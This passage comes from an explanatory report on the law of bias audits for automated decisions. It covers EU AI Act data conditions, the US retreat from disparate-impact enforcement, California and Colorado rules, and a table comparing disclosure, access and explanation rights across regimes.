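- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

The fourth condition complicates independent audits because it could prevent a lender from giving an outside auditor a file that shows each applicant's ethnic origin. The text does not specify whether a hired firm working under the lender's instructions counts as another party. The lender would be safer running the auditor's tests itself and returning only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists, but the auditor would then have to trust those totals.

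The fifth condition conflicts with the need to repeat audits. An auditor who returns a year after a correction may find that the lender has deleted the data needed to check whether the bias has come back. The lender could ask applicants for the data again, but those who answer may differ from those who answered the first time.

The first condition could also rule out the most direct method, using data on each person's origin, when another is available. The Dutch statistics office gave DUO's auditors group totals, and an organisation that can get such totals may struggle to show that it strictly needs individual data. DUO probably could not have used the new permission anyway, because its profile was a formula that people had written by hand, and the AI Act does not generally cover such systems.

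The Omnibus also states that the wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have that obligation from December 2027, but companies with systems that are not high-risk may lawfully never check, and would then have no findings to disclose.

### What is left of the American rules?

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act and has relied mainly on laws against discrimination. For decades, a large unexplained gap between groups could be enough to start a case. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. The amended Regulation B and the plan to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule are further moves away from disparate impact.

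But a president cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue an employer themselves. The value of an impact ratio now depends on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Can a gap alone support a federal claim? | Who is likely to bring a case |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, unless the employer shows that the procedure is job-related and necessary | Rejected applicants |
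| Mortgages | Yes, under housing law | Refused applicants and fair housing groups |
| Car loans and other credit | No, under Regulation B as amended | State officials or applicants, where state law allows it |

In October 2025, California's civil rights regulator explicitly brought automated hiring tools under the state's employment discrimination rules. Employers must keep the related records for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer can therefore strengthen its defense by auditing its tools and acting on the results, and a failure to test can count against it.

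Separate Californian privacy rules apply to automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. From January 1, 2027, covered businesses must notify people before using such a system, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it reached a decision. The rules apply only if the technology replaces human judgement or nearly does, which leaves room for the same disputes over coverage as New York City's law. Much of lenders' data is exempt because it falls under federal financial privacy law, so Reyes might get nothing from these rules even if she lived in California.

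Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unequal results. Users would have had to assess their systems every year, give people reasons for unfavourable decisions, and offer an appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. In August 2025, before it took effect, legislators postponed the start to June 30, 2026 so they could rework it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name in the order. The 2024 text is therefore a useful example of what a state can ask for, but a less reliable guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

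### What is an outcome audit worth without disparate-impact enforcement?

Suppose an audit finds that Harbour approves women at 0.70 times the rate of men. Without a federal claim based on results, Reyes would have to show that Harbour intended to disfavour women, and the audit would help only a little. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about preferences for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means more than knowing the consequences. A report that Harbour read and ignored would prove that it knew about the disparity. The report would be more damaging alongside other evidence, such as an email in which a manager proposes using occupation to keep the number of female borrowers down.

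Reyes would also find it harder to get such an email. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, but usually only after the claim has survived a first challenge in court. So if a gap cannot support a claim, applicants lose both the claim and the access to the lender's files that a statistical audit might have given them.

The change in federal policy gives auditors a reason to rely more on paired tests, because treating two people differently on account of race or sex remains illegal. These tests can still miss proxies such as the one at Harbour.

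Even in hiring, where the claim is still available, applicants need figures for the specific job they sought. Bommasani and colleagues found an average impact ratio of 0.65 for Black applicants across eight architecture and engineering positions, and two of the eight showed adverse impact. A rejected engineer could not tell from those figures whether the job they had wanted was one of the two. They would need the employer's own records, which the employer has little reason to produce unless a regulator is asking questions.

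### Who gets disclosure, access or explanation?

The regimes protect different people, and most of them secure only part of what an audit needs:

| Regime | Disclosure | Access | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights law after SyRI | Enough for people to follow how a system uses their data, or safeguards that make up for secrecy | A court has to be able to verify the safeguards | No general right to one |
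| British equality duty | None | The public authority must get what it needs to check for bias, or have someone independent check | None |
| EU privacy law | Notice of automated decisions, for the people affected | Regulators and courts, including to trade secrets | The person affected |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A database entry for the public, and instructions for users | Regulators, and equality bodies through them | The person affected |
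| US federal credit law | None about the model | Government supervisors, for the lenders they examine | Refused applicants, as a list of main reasons |
| California | Notice to people before use, from 2027 | Records that employers must keep, which a court can order them to produce | People who ask, from 2027 |

None of these regimes gives a university or newspaper a general right to query a lender's model or to see its decisions alongside each applicant's demographic group. Such auditors still depend on the owner's consent, limited published data or someone else's court case. European law, however, will let regulators see almost everything about a high-risk system, so the chance of finding a bias there will depend heavily on whether regulators have the staff and the inclination to look.
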